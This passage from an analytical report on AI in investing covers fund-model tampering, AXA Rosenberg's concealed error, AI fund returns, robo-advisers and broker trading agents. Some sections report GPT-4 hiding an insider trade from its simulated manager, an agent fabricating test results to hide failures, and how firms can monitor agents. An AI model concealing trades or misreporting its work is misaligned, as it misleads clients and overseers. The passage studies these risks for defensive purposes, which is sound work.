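Anyone who compares the models with one another can easily find a change this large. If the true correlation between two models' daily returns is 0.1, the correlation measured over 20 trading days will exceed 0.5 by chance only about one time in thirty. A reading of 0.9 would therefore stand out within a month. The real changes may have been subtler, but a delay of 21 months suggests that the firm wasn't looking closely rather than that the evidence was too faint.

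Accounts differ on how the scheme was discovered. Stempel reports that in 2023 employees noticed unexpectedly high correlations between Wu's models and others. The SEC's order attributes the discovery to monitoring of the database. Both may have played a part. A firm would want to monitor its database, to catch edits before they do damage, and its models' forecasts, to catch damage from any cause, including mistakes that involve no edit.

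### Gains of $450 million

The changes left some accounts with more than $400 million more than they would otherwise have had, and others with about $165 million less. Hedgeweek's *Two Sigma values rogue researcher gains and losses at $620m* reports the firm's own figures as $450 million of gains and $170 million of losses. The gains came in funds where Two Sigma's employees invest alongside outsiders, and clients bore most of the losses.

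On those figures the firm's investors were $280 million better off overall. A manager looking only at total profit would have had no reason to investigate, and a limit on losses would not have stopped the models that were making money. The clients who lost had little chance of working out why, because they could not see what their accounts would have earned with the approved parameters. Two Sigma voluntarily repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

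### The error that clients noticed at AXA Rosenberg

By contrast, nobody tampered with the model at AXA Rosenberg, a quant manager in California, and clients saw the symptoms well before they learned the cause. The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) describes a model that made investment decisions largely without human interaction. One part forecast returns, another measured risk, and an optimiser weighed the two to recommend a portfolio.

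In April 2007 the firm introduced a new version of the risk component. Two programmers wrote the code linking it to the optimiser, and no one independently checked their work. Some risk figures arrived as decimals and others as percentages, and the code failed to convert them to the same scale. The optimiser would have treated an industry risk of 5%, sent as 0.05, as 0.05%. If an optimiser penalises variance, as the three-stock fund's does, understating a risk by a factor of 100 shrinks its penalty by a factor of 10,000. The error effectively removed the penalty for concentrating the portfolio in one industry.

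The firm ran simulations before the launch, but they did not reveal the error. Clients complained that their portfolios were too exposed to certain industries. An employee found the cause only in June 2009, when he compared the existing risk component with its planned replacement and got unexpected results.

He wanted to fix the error at once. Barr Rosenberg, the co-founder who had created the model, told staff to keep quiet and wait for the new version. In October 2009 a director asked about the model's poor performance, and Rosenberg told the board that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. By then the firm had fixed the error in US portfolios. Its investment committee had approved the correction, although some members did not know about the error. Clients learned of it only in April 2010, after SEC examiners had announced a visit.

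The error affected 608 of the firm's 1,421 client portfolios and caused $217 million in losses. According to the SEC (2011), AXA Rosenberg repaid that sum and paid a $25 million penalty, and Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry. Neither he nor the firm admitted or denied the findings. The SEC called these the first enforcement actions to arise from errors in a quantitative investment model.

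The original mistake was ordinary. It lasted 26 months because nobody had a second, independent version of the risk component to compare with the first, and then several more months because the person who controlled the model didn't want anyone to know. Employees at both firms had pointed out the problem long before clients heard of it. A way for junior employees to warn someone with the power and will to act would have helped more than better software.

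### When an AI tunes the models

Wu needed only permission to edit a number, and an AI agent that tunes a fund's models would have that permission as part of its job. In the Dutch regulator's survey, most of the proprietary traders that used AI already used it to tune their algorithms' parameters.

Separating code from parameters gives even less protection when the model is a neural network. A few hundred lines of code may describe the network's structure, while millions of parameters determine its predictions, so a firm that locked only the code would protect almost nothing. The firm also can't treat every changed parameter as suspicious, because retraining on new data legitimately changes millions at once.

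Comparing the models' forecasts is more practical. Each evening, a firm can run the approved and live versions of a model on the same data. In the decorrelation example, the approved version would forecast 1% and the live one 5%, so the firm would know something was wrong without having to find the edited parameter.

Corruption is harder to notice if an AI has permission to improve the model, since today's version is supposed to differ from yesterday's. The firm has to decide how much difference to tolerate. Forecasts that grow by 1% of their size every night might pass each nightly check, yet they would double in 70 nights. So the firm should also compare the live model with the last version a person approved.

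Tests need protection too. Wu allegedly used misleading data to get his models through, and an AI can also produce false test results. *DecepEval* (2026), a set of tests for deception by AI agents, cites a user's report that the coding platform Replit's agent fabricated data and test results to conceal failures. This is one customer's account of a coding tool, but a fund that let the same agent build and test a model would be exposed to the same problem. The remedy, which AXA Rosenberg lacked, is for someone else to check the model, using data and software that its builder can't alter.

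### Experiments with deceptive trading agents

In 2023, Scheurer and co-authors ran the best-known experiment on whether an AI trader would hide its own misconduct. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, play an investment manager in a simulated company, put it under pressure to perform, and gave it a tip based on inside information. GPT-4 made the trade and left the tip out of its report to its fictional manager, though nobody had instructed it to lie.

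GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but people still disagree about what it proved. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) treats it as direct evidence that an AI told to maximise returns might appear to obey the rules while concealing risky trades or market manipulation. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that it shows less, because the experimenters supplied the character, the goal and the pressure, and GPT-4 continued the story. How often it traded on the tip depended heavily on whether the instructions were permissive or strongly discouraged such trades.

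Shkolnikov's other main objection is that a false report may be due to chance. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the report may not be the one it was most likely to produce. Shkolnikov imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it will trade and not admit it. That looks like deceit, but it comes from chance rather than any intent to mislead.

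He proposes comparing a model's false denials of the illegal trade, which protect the profit, with false confessions to a trade it never made, which gain it nothing. A model that tends to make false denials but not false confessions is responding to the advantage of misleading someone, while one that tends to make both may just be unreliable.

A client who loses money to a false report may not care whether the model concealed trades at random or selectively, and Shkolnikov accepts that deceptive behaviour can do harm whatever produced it. But the difference matters to a firm designing its checks. A system that flips a coin to decide whether to admit each illegal trade has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of concealing ten in a row, so routine questions would soon expose it. A model that conceals trades only when its manager has no other way of finding out could answer every routine question honestly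 and still hide the trades that mattered.

Shkolnikov's own tests, which included simulated stock trading, give some support to both sides. In two families of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), behaviour that looked deceptive sometimes arose without any mechanism aimed at deceiving. In other tests, how strongly the model favoured a misleading answer depended on what the recipient knew. This second result should worry a fund more. The tests don't establish how often the strongest commercial models would behave this way when managing real money.

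*DecepEval* includes over 1,500 test cases that vary both the task and the conditions that might encourage deception, such as pressure and incentives. Many earlier tests used simplified settings such as card games or, like the 2023 experiment, studied one kind of pressure in one task. A broad set of cases is much more useful to a firm that wants to know when to be suspicious. Meanwhile, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

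### How an AI would differ from Wu

Wu's alleged motive was pay, and his rose more than eightfold in a year, which might have prompted someone to ask what his models were doing. In January 2023 someone posted anonymously on the Chinese social media site Xiaohongshu a chart of a quant's earnings that ended at $23.5 million. The post went viral, and people in the industry guessed that it came from someone at Two Sigma, according to West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025). An AI agent has no salary to attract attention and no apartment for prosecutors to seize, and the threat of prison can't deter it.

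An AI has no obvious reason to want a bonus, so the Two Sigma case is poor evidence that one would tamper with a model on purpose. But a fund can accidentally create something similar to a bonus. If it runs many agents and keeps the ones whose models score best, an agent that copies a successful model will tend to be kept, just as copying allegedly made Wu rich. The portfolio would end up with the same hidden concentration even if no agent tried to deceive anyone.

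Profits helped to hide the changes at Two Sigma because duplicating good forecasts made money for many accounts. An AI that steered money towards some other goal would often earn lower returns, and clients might complain. Clients of AXA Rosenberg did complain, but it still took two years to find the cause.

A firm can also monitor and test an agent in ways it could never use on an employee. It can record every edit the agent makes, run it a thousand times on the same task, or give it a fake database and see what it changes. But an agent could alter thousands of models in the time Wu would have needed to alter one, so a firm that reviewed those records only once a month might find the damage already done.

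## Whether AI-run funds invest well enough to attract capital

Firms have little reason to let an AI tune their models, and to pay for the checks it needs, unless clients want the result. So far, the AI-run funds that ordinary savers can buy have performed poorly and attracted little money. Four US exchange-traded funds (AIEQ, AIUP, AINT and HIAI) held about $124 million in total on the latest figures, compared with $4.5 billion in Bridgewater's AI fund.

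### Funds run by AI and funds that buy AI

Rompotis (2026), in *A Study on the Performance of Actively and Passively Managed Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the label "AI ETF" covers both funds run by AI and funds that buy shares in AI companies. He studied 47 AI ETFs up to the end of 2025. Most had no statistically significant alpha, and the passive ones outperformed the active ones. But he describes the funds mainly as ones that invest in the AI industry, so his results are weak evidence of whether machines can pick shares.

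CXO Advisory, an investment research site, lists ten ETFs that use AI to pick assets, and they differ a lot. One uses a rules-based method to buy the US shares that people discuss most favourably online. Two others began using an AI adviser only at the start of 2022, so CXO Advisory ignores their earlier returns.

Two of the ten funds, both from the fund company Teucrium, used machine learning to bet on commodities and have since closed. The metals fund had closed by May 2024 and the agriculture fund by August. A list of funds on sale today would leave them out, making the group look better than it was. If three funds return 10% each and a fourth loses 30% and closes, the average return is zero, but the average for the surviving funds is 10%.

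### AIEQ since 2017

The Amplify AI Powered Equity ETF (AIEQ) launched in October 2017 and has one of the longest records of any AI-run fund. Its model comes from the company EquBot and runs on IBM's Watson platform. According to Amplify ETFs, the model analyses news, social media, analysts' reports and financial statements for thousands of US companies.

For its first six years AIEQ was an actively managed fund. Each day, according to ETF Managers Trust's *Semi-Annual Report* (2023), its model ranked companies by how likely they were to benefit from current economic conditions, trends and world events. It picked the companies with the most potential over the next twelve months, usually about 30 to 200 of them, and weighted them aiming to make the fund about as volatile as the US market. At the end of March 2023 its ten largest holdings included the video game retailer GameStop, which had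 been one of its best performers, and First Republic Bank, which failed a month later. Over the previous six months the fund had gained 1.29%, while the S&P 500 had gained 15.62%.

AIEQ became an index fund during the year to September 2024, but it tracks EquBot's own index. The model still picks the shares, now once a month. Although AIEQ is legally an index fund, outsiders can't work out next month's purchases as they could for a typical index fund, because EquBot doesn't disclose its weighting method. The holdings can change a lot within months. Nvidia was the largest in July 2026, at 8.8% of the fund, according to Pensions & Investments' *AIEQ*. By November, Nvidia had dropped out of the top ten and American Express was the largest holding.

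From launch to September 2024, AIEQ returned 8.22% a year, compared with 14.33% for the S&P 500, according to Amplify ETFs' *Annual Shareholder Report* (2024). Over that period, $10,000 would have grown to about $17,300 in AIEQ and $25,400 in the index. By the end of October 2026, the AIEQ investment would have been worth $22,463, still less than the index investment was worth in September 2024.

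AIEQ's annual fee of 0.75% explains only a small part of the gap, and trading costs may explain some of the rest. In the year of the switch, the fund's turnover was 1,159%, equivalent to replacing its whole portfolio nearly once a month. Amplify ETFs said the fund fell short that year because its method had difficulty keeping pace with the technology shares driving the S&P 500. Many human managers had the same difficulty, but the fund's AI was expected to do better because it could read news about thousands of companies.

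Clients withdrew a net $63 million from the fund in the five years to October 2026, including $16 million in the last year, according to ETF Central. The fund's assets fell from $122 million in July 2026 to $111 million at the end of October.

### How much of AIEQ's return is its own

To allow for how much market risk a fund took, analysts estimate its alpha with a regression:

*R*(fund) − *R*(cash) = α + β × [*R*(market) − *R*(cash)] + ε

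Each *R* is the return over one period, such as a month. Beta (β) measures how strongly the fund moves with the market. With a beta of 1.2, the fund tends to gain an extra 1.2% when the market beats cash by 1%. Epsilon (ε) is the variation from period to period that the market doesn't explain, and it averages zero. Alpha (α) is the fund's average return beyond what an investor could have had by mixing an index fund with cash.

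ETF Research Center's *AI Powered Equity ETF* gives AIEQ a beta of 0.96 against the S&P 500 and an R-squared of 90%, meaning that the market explains 90% of the variance in the fund's returns and the other 10% is the fund's own. Because variance is volatility squared, the 10% figure understates how much the fund moves on its own. If the fund's total volatility is 22%, roughly its level over the past five years, the volatility not explained by the market is 22% × √0.10, or about 7%.

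A fund with a high R-squared can still be good if it has a large alpha, but AIEQ's alpha seems to be negative. If cash earned 2% a year up to September 2024, alpha was roughly 8.22 − 2 − 0.96 × (14.33 − 2), or −5.6% a year. The assumed return on cash hardly affects this estimate because beta is so close to 1.

A fund with no skill would do this badly by chance only about one time in sixty, assuming independent swings of 7% a year, which would typically move a seven-year average by about 2.6 points. The true chance is probably higher, because AIEQ's huge shortfall in the six months to March 2023 suggests that it used to follow the market less closely. It is also hard to prove that a fund is good. With the same swings, a fund with a true alpha of 2% a year would need about 49 years for its average to get two standard errors above zero.

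AIEQ's holdings are much more distinctive than its returns. ETF Research Center measures only about a 27% overlap between its holdings and those of a large S&P 500 ETF. A saver who buys AIEQ gets something close to the market's ups and downs but pays 25 times the S&P 500 fund's 0.03% fee. However, the model's choices make a real difference to which companies receive the money.

### FINQ's funds and HIAI

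FINQ, an investment technology company, launched two ETFs in February 2026 that delegate investment decisions more completely than AIEQ did at the start. FINQ's *Supplement to the Summary Prospectuses* (2026) and the prospectus filed with it describe a model that ranks all 500 shares in the S&P 500 every day. One ETF, AIUP, typically buys the top 14 to 20. The other, AINT, buys the top 10 to 14 and sells short the same number from the bottom. FINQ says the model "does not predict future performance", but buying the top-ranked shares makes sense only if the ranking carries some information about future returns.

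FINQ promises not to override the model's choices except to keep the funds within the rules, though its staff monitor the output for malfunctions. The prospectus names three human portfolio managers who are responsible for the funds day to day, but none of them has the job of deciding whether a share is worth buying. Two work for FINQ and earn fixed salaries that don't depend on performance. The third, Charles Ragauss of the adviser Tidal, oversees trading. At the end of 2025 he was also a manager of 101 other funds with $21 billion, and Weiss Ratings lists him as a manager of AIEQ too.

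Press coverage of FINQ is mostly promotional. TNW's *FINQ launches two AI-managed ETFs on NYSE Arca* (2026), a contributed article that TNW says it has not verified, credits FINQ's AIUP fund with "maintaining broad index alignment". But FINQ (2026) reported to shareholders that AIUP held 15 stocks at the end of March, with 46% of its money in Meta, Nvidia and Amazon.

Such a concentrated portfolio can do very well for a while. AIUP gained 31.3% between its launch and the end of September, according to ETF Research Center's *FINQ FIRST U.S. Large Cap AI-Managed Equity ETF*. By 27 November its shares cost $21.76, down from a high of $32.83, according to Stock Analysis' *FINQ FIRST U.S. Large Cap AI-Managed Equity ETF (AIUP)*. If the high came at the end of September, the fund started at about $25 a share and its first investors had lost around 13% by 27 November. Neither the gain nor the loss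 is good evidence of how well the model invests. The fund's volatility was about 25% a year even before the fall, so luck alone could easily have produced a 31% gain in eight months.

AINT is more informative, because its short positions are supposed to cancel out the market's movements. It fell just as far, from a high of $35.99 to $23.79, according to Stock Analysis' *FINQ DOLLAR NEUTRAL U.S. Large Cap AI-Managed Equity ETF (AINT)*. It lost 12.8% in the month to 26 October, while AIEQ lost about 1% in October. So the ranking probably failed badly that month, though equal dollars on both sides don't remove all market risk. If a fund buys $100 of shares with a beta of 1.5 and sells short $100 with a beta of 0.7, it loses $8 when the market falls 10%. In May, AINT's largest purchases were all technology or internet companies.

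HIAI is newer still, having first traded on one of Cboe's exchanges on 21 August 2026, according to Cboe (2026). Four days later it held $0.51 million, according to Pensions & Investments' *HIAI*. Every week its model picks from the 1,000 most easily traded US shares. The model also decides how much of the fund to keep in shares, from 0% to 100%, according to SoFi's *Ai Funds High Conviction US Equity AI-Managed ETF (HIAI)*. That is a bigger decision to delegate than which shares to buy, and there are too few results to judge how well the model makes it.

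At these sizes the funds are too small to cover their costs from fees. HIAI's 0.87% fee would bring in about $4,400 a year on its August assets, and AIUP's 0.70% fee about $26,000 on the $3.7 million it held in late November. Unless they grow, they are likely to close, as Teucrium's did.

### Language models trading by themselves

AIEQ's model dates from before ChatGPT, so its record may be a poor guide to how newer AI would perform. Several groups have tested language models more directly by giving each one the same money and information and letting it trade on its own.

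The best-known test is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. In its first season, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, six models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money and could borrow to make larger bets.

| Model | Result after 17 days |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max (Alibaba) | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | −31% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | −57% |
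| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | −63% |

Together the six traders turned $60,000 into about $43,000. Qwen's celebrated win is weak evidence of skill, because in a contest like this someone would usually make a large gain by luck. Suppose a trader who borrows this heavily and guesses at random has a one in five chance of gaining more than 22% in 17 days. With six such traders, the chance that at least one does it is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. The large losses are somewhat better evidence of a lack of skill, because trading fees and heavy borrowing reliably hurt a trader without it.

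Nof1 then ran a two-week season in US shares, with each model trading under four sets of instructions. An unreleased version of Grok won and was the only model to make money overall. Luck could explain the change of winner, but so could the changes in the market and the model.

*StockBench* (2025) gave each model $100,000 in simulated money to trade 20 large US shares, using replayed prices from March to June 2025. The best model earned about 2.5%, while holding all the shares earned 0.4%. Most of the other models finished within two or three percentage points of the return from holding, and four months is far too short to tell such small differences from chance. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) followed 21 models for 50 days in live markets and found that those with high scores on a popular chatbot ranking did not trade better.

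All the models in these tests are at least a year old, and current ones are far more capable. The tests show that general ability did not lead to trading profits in 2025, but they are weak evidence about what the best models could earn now. A few weeks of trading with a new model wouldn't be enough to answer that either.

### Why tests on past data flatter a language model

Testing a language model on twenty years of old prices, as quants do with ordinary models, would be much quicker, but the model's training text usually covers those years. If a researcher gives it the headlines of January 2020 and asks whether to buy airline shares, it may recommend selling them because its training text described the pandemic. The back-test would then count this recall as a successful forecast.

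A model that has memorized even a small share of past outcomes can look skilled in a back-test. Suppose a model has no skill, so it is right half the time, but has memorized the outcome in one case in ten. In the back-test it will be right in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%, of cases, which many quant funds would be delighted with. In live trading it will fall back to 50%, because the outcomes haven't happened yet.

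*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that language models could recall, often exactly, economic figures and index levels from before their training ended. Telling a model to ignore what happened after a certain date did not reliably prevent this recall. Neither did hiding company names, because the models could often work out the company and the date from context. Memory doesn't always help, however. When Glasserman and Lin (2023) removed company names from headlines, GPT's trading signals improved even within the training period, apparently because its knowledge of the companies had interfered with how it assessed the news.

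The safest approach is to test a model only on data from after its training, as *StockBench* did. But the same test would overstate the skill of a model trained in 2026, because its training data probably includes text about the spring of 2025. Bridgewater's forecaster had a related problem because answers could leak in through web searches, though a researcher can at least inspect those.

### The best case for the machines

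The strongest evidence for the optimists comes from *The Shadow Price of "Public" Information* (2025), by deHaan and co-authors. They trained an AI analyst on earlier market data and had it adjust the portfolios of US share funds every quarter from 1990 to 2020, using only public information. The human managers earned an average alpha of $2.8 million a quarter. The AI's changes added another $17.1 million a quarter, and it did better than 93% of the managers over the thirty years.

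The result covers far more time and money than any live test, and the AI gained its advantage by making better use of public information. But the result comes from a simulation, and nobody could have run this model in 1990. The AI also faced no rivals with a similar tool. deHaan has acknowledged that much of the advantage would disappear if every investor used the same tool.

The reason is that buying on a forecast raises the price, which leaves less profit for later buyers. If a model finds a $100 share that is worth $105, its first user can earn 5%. Once other users have pushed the price up to $104, the next one can earn less than 1%. McLean and Pontiff (2016) measured this kind of decline for 97 published ways of predicting share returns and found that profits were 58% lower after publication. The same reduction would cut the AI analyst's gain to about $7 million a quarter, still more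 than double what the managers earned. Widespread use could cut the gain much further, since an AI tool is easier to copy than a method from an academic paper.

Studies of real funds report less dramatic and more mixed results. Among those that Rompotis reviews, Chen and Ren (2022) found that AI-powered mutual funds did not beat the market but did better than comparable funds run by people, partly because their trading costs were lower. That explanation hardly fits AIEQ, which has very high turnover. Grobys and co-authors (2022) found that the most automated hedge funds beat the least automated by at least half a percentage point a month. Deng (2025) found that AI funds did much worse than institutional investors in falling markets because they failed to adapt. ESMA found no clear difference between AI funds and other funds in the EU.

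AI may also be better at investing than the publicly sold funds suggest. A firm with a very good model would earn more by trading its own money, or by charging hedge fund fees on a limited amount, than by selling the model to everyone for 0.75% a year. Renaissance, for example, keeps its Medallion fund for its own people. Savers are therefore likely to be offered the weaker models, and we can't judge the private ones from the record of AI ETFs.

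Delegation can also grow without AI-run products winning new clients. AQR can raise the share of learned signals in a fund its clients already own, and an ordinary manager may adopt a model because it is cheaper than analysts, even if it picks shares no better. An unimpressive model could therefore spread widely. AIEQ's clients at least knew they were buying an AI's choices and could leave when they didn't like the results.

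## What savers hand over to robo-advisers and AI agents

Robo-advisers' customers mostly own index funds, so they can do well even if AI never becomes able to pick shares that beat the market. In 2026 several US brokers began offering AI agents that take instructions in plain English and can place orders. These agents are much less predictable than robo-advisers.

### From a questionnaire to a portfolio

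A robo-adviser's questionnaire asks, for example, when the customer will need the money and what she would do if her savings fell by a fifth. The software turns her answers into a risk score. In a hypothetical version, she gets 30 points out of 40 because she won't need the money for 20 years, 20 out of 40 because she would keep her investments through a fall but not buy more, and 10 out of 20 for a steady but modest income. Her total of 60 gives her a target mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds. Somebody at the firm decided that her income should count for half as much as her time horizon, and that 60 points should mean 60% in shares. Another firm could recommend 70% in shares for the same answers.

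A saver deposits $10,000, with a target mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds. Shares rise by about 29% while bonds stay flat, so her portfolio drifts to 66% shares and 34% bonds. The software rebalances whenever the mix is more than five percentage points off target, so it sells $706 of shares and buys bonds with the money.

| | At the start | After shares rise | After rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | $6,000 (60%) | $7,765 (66%) | $7,059 (60%) |
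| Bonds | $4,000 (40%) | $4,000 (34%) | $4,706 (40%) |
| Total | $10,000 | $11,765 | $11,765 |

The main purpose of the sale is to control risk. If shares then fall by 20%, she is $141 better off than if the software had done nothing, and if they rise by 20%, she is $141 worse off. About $160 of the $706 is profit, so in an ordinary US account she would also owe $24 in tax at a 15% rate. If she deposited another $1,176 that week, the software could put all of it into bonds and restore the mix without selling anything.

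Some robo-advisers also sell funds that have fallen in value to lower a saver's tax bill, which is known as tax-loss harvesting. Suppose a saver paid $2,000 for a fund that is now worth $1,600. The software sells it and buys a similar fund, so her portfolio hardly changes, but she can set the $400 loss against gains on other investments and, at a 15% tax rate, save $60 this year. Most of that tax is only postponed, because her new fund has a purchase price of $1,600 for tax purposes and she will owe more when she eventually sells it. US rules also disallow the loss if she buys essentially the same fund within 30 days before or after the sale, even in an account at another firm that the software has no access to.

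A program does all this more reliably than most people would. But the customer has handed over more than the trading. The firm wrote the questions, chose the funds and decided how much of the portfolio to hold in cash, and she would struggle to tell whether it made those choices for her benefit or its own.

### The cash in Schwab's portfolios

Schwab's robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, charged no advisory fee. Each of its model portfolios held between 6% and 29.4% of the customer's money in cash, according to ThinkAdvisor (2022). Schwab moved that cash to its own bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid customers.

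From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab told customers that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in their robo-adviser portfolios. The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) describes internal analyses showing that, under most market conditions, holding that cash would earn customers less for the same risk. The SEC's enforcement director said Schwab had set the cash level based on how much money it wanted to make.

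If a customer has a $100,000 portfolio with 15% in cash, and the bank pays her 0.5% on that cash when bonds would have paid 2.5%, she loses $300 a year on the $15,000. A robo-adviser with an open fee of 0.25% would have charged her $250. In Schwab's own models, the cash likewise reduced returns by about as much as an advisory fee would have when shares and other assets did better than cash.

Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to the harmed customers, without admitting or denying the findings. The sum included a $135 million penalty, about three times the $46 million of gains they had to give up, according to a database of enforcement cases at NYU Law. Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million* (2022) reports Schwab's reply that customers could choose to pay no advisory fee in return for letting it hold some of their money in cash, and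 that it did not hide that it earned revenue from its services. That is a good bargain to offer, but customers could judge it only if they knew how much holding the cash cost them.

Schwab chose the cash levels itself and its software followed them correctly, whereas at Two Sigma someone allegedly changed the numbers without the firm's knowledge. A Schwab customer who checked her portfolio against its target would have found that they matched. These portfolios must still hold cash, but in June 2026 Schwab was paying 3.21% on it, a rate tied to the yield of one of its money market funds, which makes a large hidden cost much less likely.

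Robo-advisers earn little from their advisory fees alone. Michael Kitces, who writes about financial planning, estimated in 2022 that most earn only about 0.25% a year, according to ThinkAdvisor. That is $25 on a $10,000 account, so a firm that spends $300 on advertising to win such a customer needs twelve years to earn it back. Even some large banks have left the business. In 2024 JPMorgan Chase closed its robo-adviser, and Goldman Sachs transferred its Marcus Invest customers to Betterment, one of the original independent firms.

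### Who gains from robo-advice

*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019), the best-known field study, found that robo-advice helped the customers who had been investing worst. It examined a tool that a large Indian broker introduced in 2015. The tool analysed the shares a customer held, calculated a better-balanced mix and let the customer carry out all the trades together. Customers who choose such a tool may differ from those who don't, so the researchers also compared customers who answered the broker's sales calls and adopted the tool with customers the broker had called but failed to reach.

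Customers who had held fewer than five shares became more diversified, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns. Those who had held more than ten traded more afterwards and on average did no better. This is unsurprising, because each added share reduces volatility by less than the one before. If every share has a volatility of 40% and each pair has a correlation of 0.25, an equal portfolio of *n* shares has a volatility of 40% × √(0.25 + 0.75/*n*). Going from two shares to ten cuts volatility from 32% to 23%, but going from ten to twenty cuts it only to about 21%.

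The tool also reduced some bad habits in both groups, such as selling winners too early and chasing recent trends, but did not eliminate them. Customers still had to approve its trades, so this is evidence about advice that people could easily accept, and only partly about fully automated portfolios.

In *Who Benefits from Robo-Advising?*, Rossi and Utkus (2020) studied a large US service that combines software with human advisers. Investors who had managed their own portfolios before joining held fewer individual shares and more index funds afterwards, and earned better returns for the risk they took. The largest gains went to people who had little experience or who had been holding a lot of cash, trading often or paying for expensive funds.

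The people with most to gain from a robo-adviser don't always sign up, and those who do may not leave it alone. In *Human–Robot Interaction*, Ge, Zheng and colleagues (2021) worked with a leading peer-to-peer lending company, where savers lend directly to borrowers and can let a robo-adviser choose the loans. Savers whose own choices had led to more defaults were less likely to use it. Users adjusted how much they relied on it in response to its recent results, which often left them worse off. A loan portfolio differs from a retirement account, but the mistake is easy to make with either, because a few bad months are weak evidence of whether a method works.

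The evidence favours simple robo-advice for savers who would otherwise hold shares in only three companies or leave everything in cash. It gives much less reason to expect benefits from a tool that makes trading easier for investors who are already active.

### Agents that can place orders

Robinhood wants active traders to use its agents. On 27 May 2026 the broker began letting customers connect their own AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets a language model use outside services. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) lists similar launches by Public in March and by Coinbase and SoFi in June. In late September Robinhood put agents inside its own app, so customers no longer needed technical skill. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration that offered a choice of three models from OpenAI and Anthropic.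 A customer could type "Buy $200 of Ford stock" or set up a "Loop" that would, for example, check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions held.

The main safeguard is a separate account for the agent. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, but can trade only in that one. The customer's data also goes to the AI company, whose terms then govern it.

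The second safeguard is human approval. According to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, the customer reviews each trade in the app before it goes through, unless she turns this setting off. But a strategy meant to run overnight is of little use if it has to wait for her to wake up, so the customers with the most active agents have the most reason to turn approvals off.

She can also limit how much the agent trades at a time, but this gives her limited protection because the agent may trade often. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested the agent before its release, allowed automated tasks to run as often as every minute. If the public version allows the same, an agent with a limit of $50 per trade could buy $19,500 of shares in a 6½-hour trading day, provided the account held that much. Under those terms, switching the agent off stopped new orders but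 didn't cancel ones it had already sent. The amount she puts in the account is a more important limit, though it may not cap her losses with some complex options strategies, which can lose more than the original investment.

Customers have adopted the agents quickly but entrusted them with small sums. They had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, according to The Information, and Roberts reports that more than 150,000 customers had one by late September. A month later the accounts held over $250 million, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the company's earnings call. That is about twice as much as the four AI-run ETFs hold combined, but only 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on Robinhood's platform. The average is roughly $1,700 per customer, or less if more people had joined by then.

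Roberts also reports that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. That would be 200 times a day for each customer with an account, so the figure probably includes requests for prices and account data as well as orders.

Small costs matter because each account holds so little. Robinhood is offering its cheapest model free until the end of 2026 and charges customers to use the others. It expects the cost of most transactions to be negligible, but a customer who spent $1 a month on a $1,700 account would pay 0.7% a year, nearly as much as AIEQ's fee and almost three times what Kitces says a robo-adviser earns. Live tests in 2025 gave no sign that a language model's general ability leads to trading profits.

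It is too early for a useful record of what goes wrong. Seven House Democrats sent the SEC 13 questions about these products in June, but they accused nobody of wrongdoing. Robinhood warns that agents can misread instructions, act on outdated information and be hard to stop in time, and its terms leave the customer to bear the losses. Robinhood (2026) announced at the launch that its support team can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did, so the company should also have the best evidence of how often these problems occur.

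### An instruction with no fixed meaning

One of the sample instructions in Robinhood's overview is to buy $100 of a share every time its price falls by 2% or more in a day. This is nearly the kind of rule a conventional program follows, but it leaves some details open, for example whether to buy once or twice if the price falls 2%, recovers and falls again the same afternoon. A programmer has to decide that before a conventional program can run, and the program then does the same thing every time, whereas an agent may decide differently on different days.

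Another sample instruction is to build a portfolio of "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain". The agent must decide almost everything, including how obscure a company must be and whether a maker of cooling pipes belongs to the supply chain.

The saver with $11,765 could give an agent an equally vague task, to keep her portfolio "moderately safe". When the news is quiet, the agent might take that to mean 60% shares and sell $706 worth, as the robo-adviser did. After a night of alarming news, it might take it to mean 50% and sell $1,882 worth, even though neither her instruction nor the software had changed. She would find it hard to show that either sale was a mistake.

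This makes a problem like Schwab's harder to find. Schwab's cash levels were fixed numbers that investigators could compare with the firm's internal analyses. An agent's interpretation of "moderately safe" may exist only in its reasoning for a particular trade, and a slight bias towards trades that profit the broker could look like a series of reasonable judgements. There is no evidence that Robinhood's agents have such a bias. A cautious customer can avoid much of the ambiguity by having the agent turn her wishes into exact rules once, reading them, and letting ordinary software carry them out, though she would then have something close to a robo-adviser.

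### Many savers asking the same model

Robo-advisers also give thousands of people similar portfolios, but these mostly hold broad index funds, and the robo-advisers rebalance them by selling whatever has risen. Agents can choose single shares for customers who believe they are acting independently, which is why the House Democrats cited the risk of herding in their letter. Differences in customers' instructions, and in a model's answers from one run to the next, should make the trades less alike. Leung and colleagues found that professional funds using AI traded only slightly more alike than other funds.

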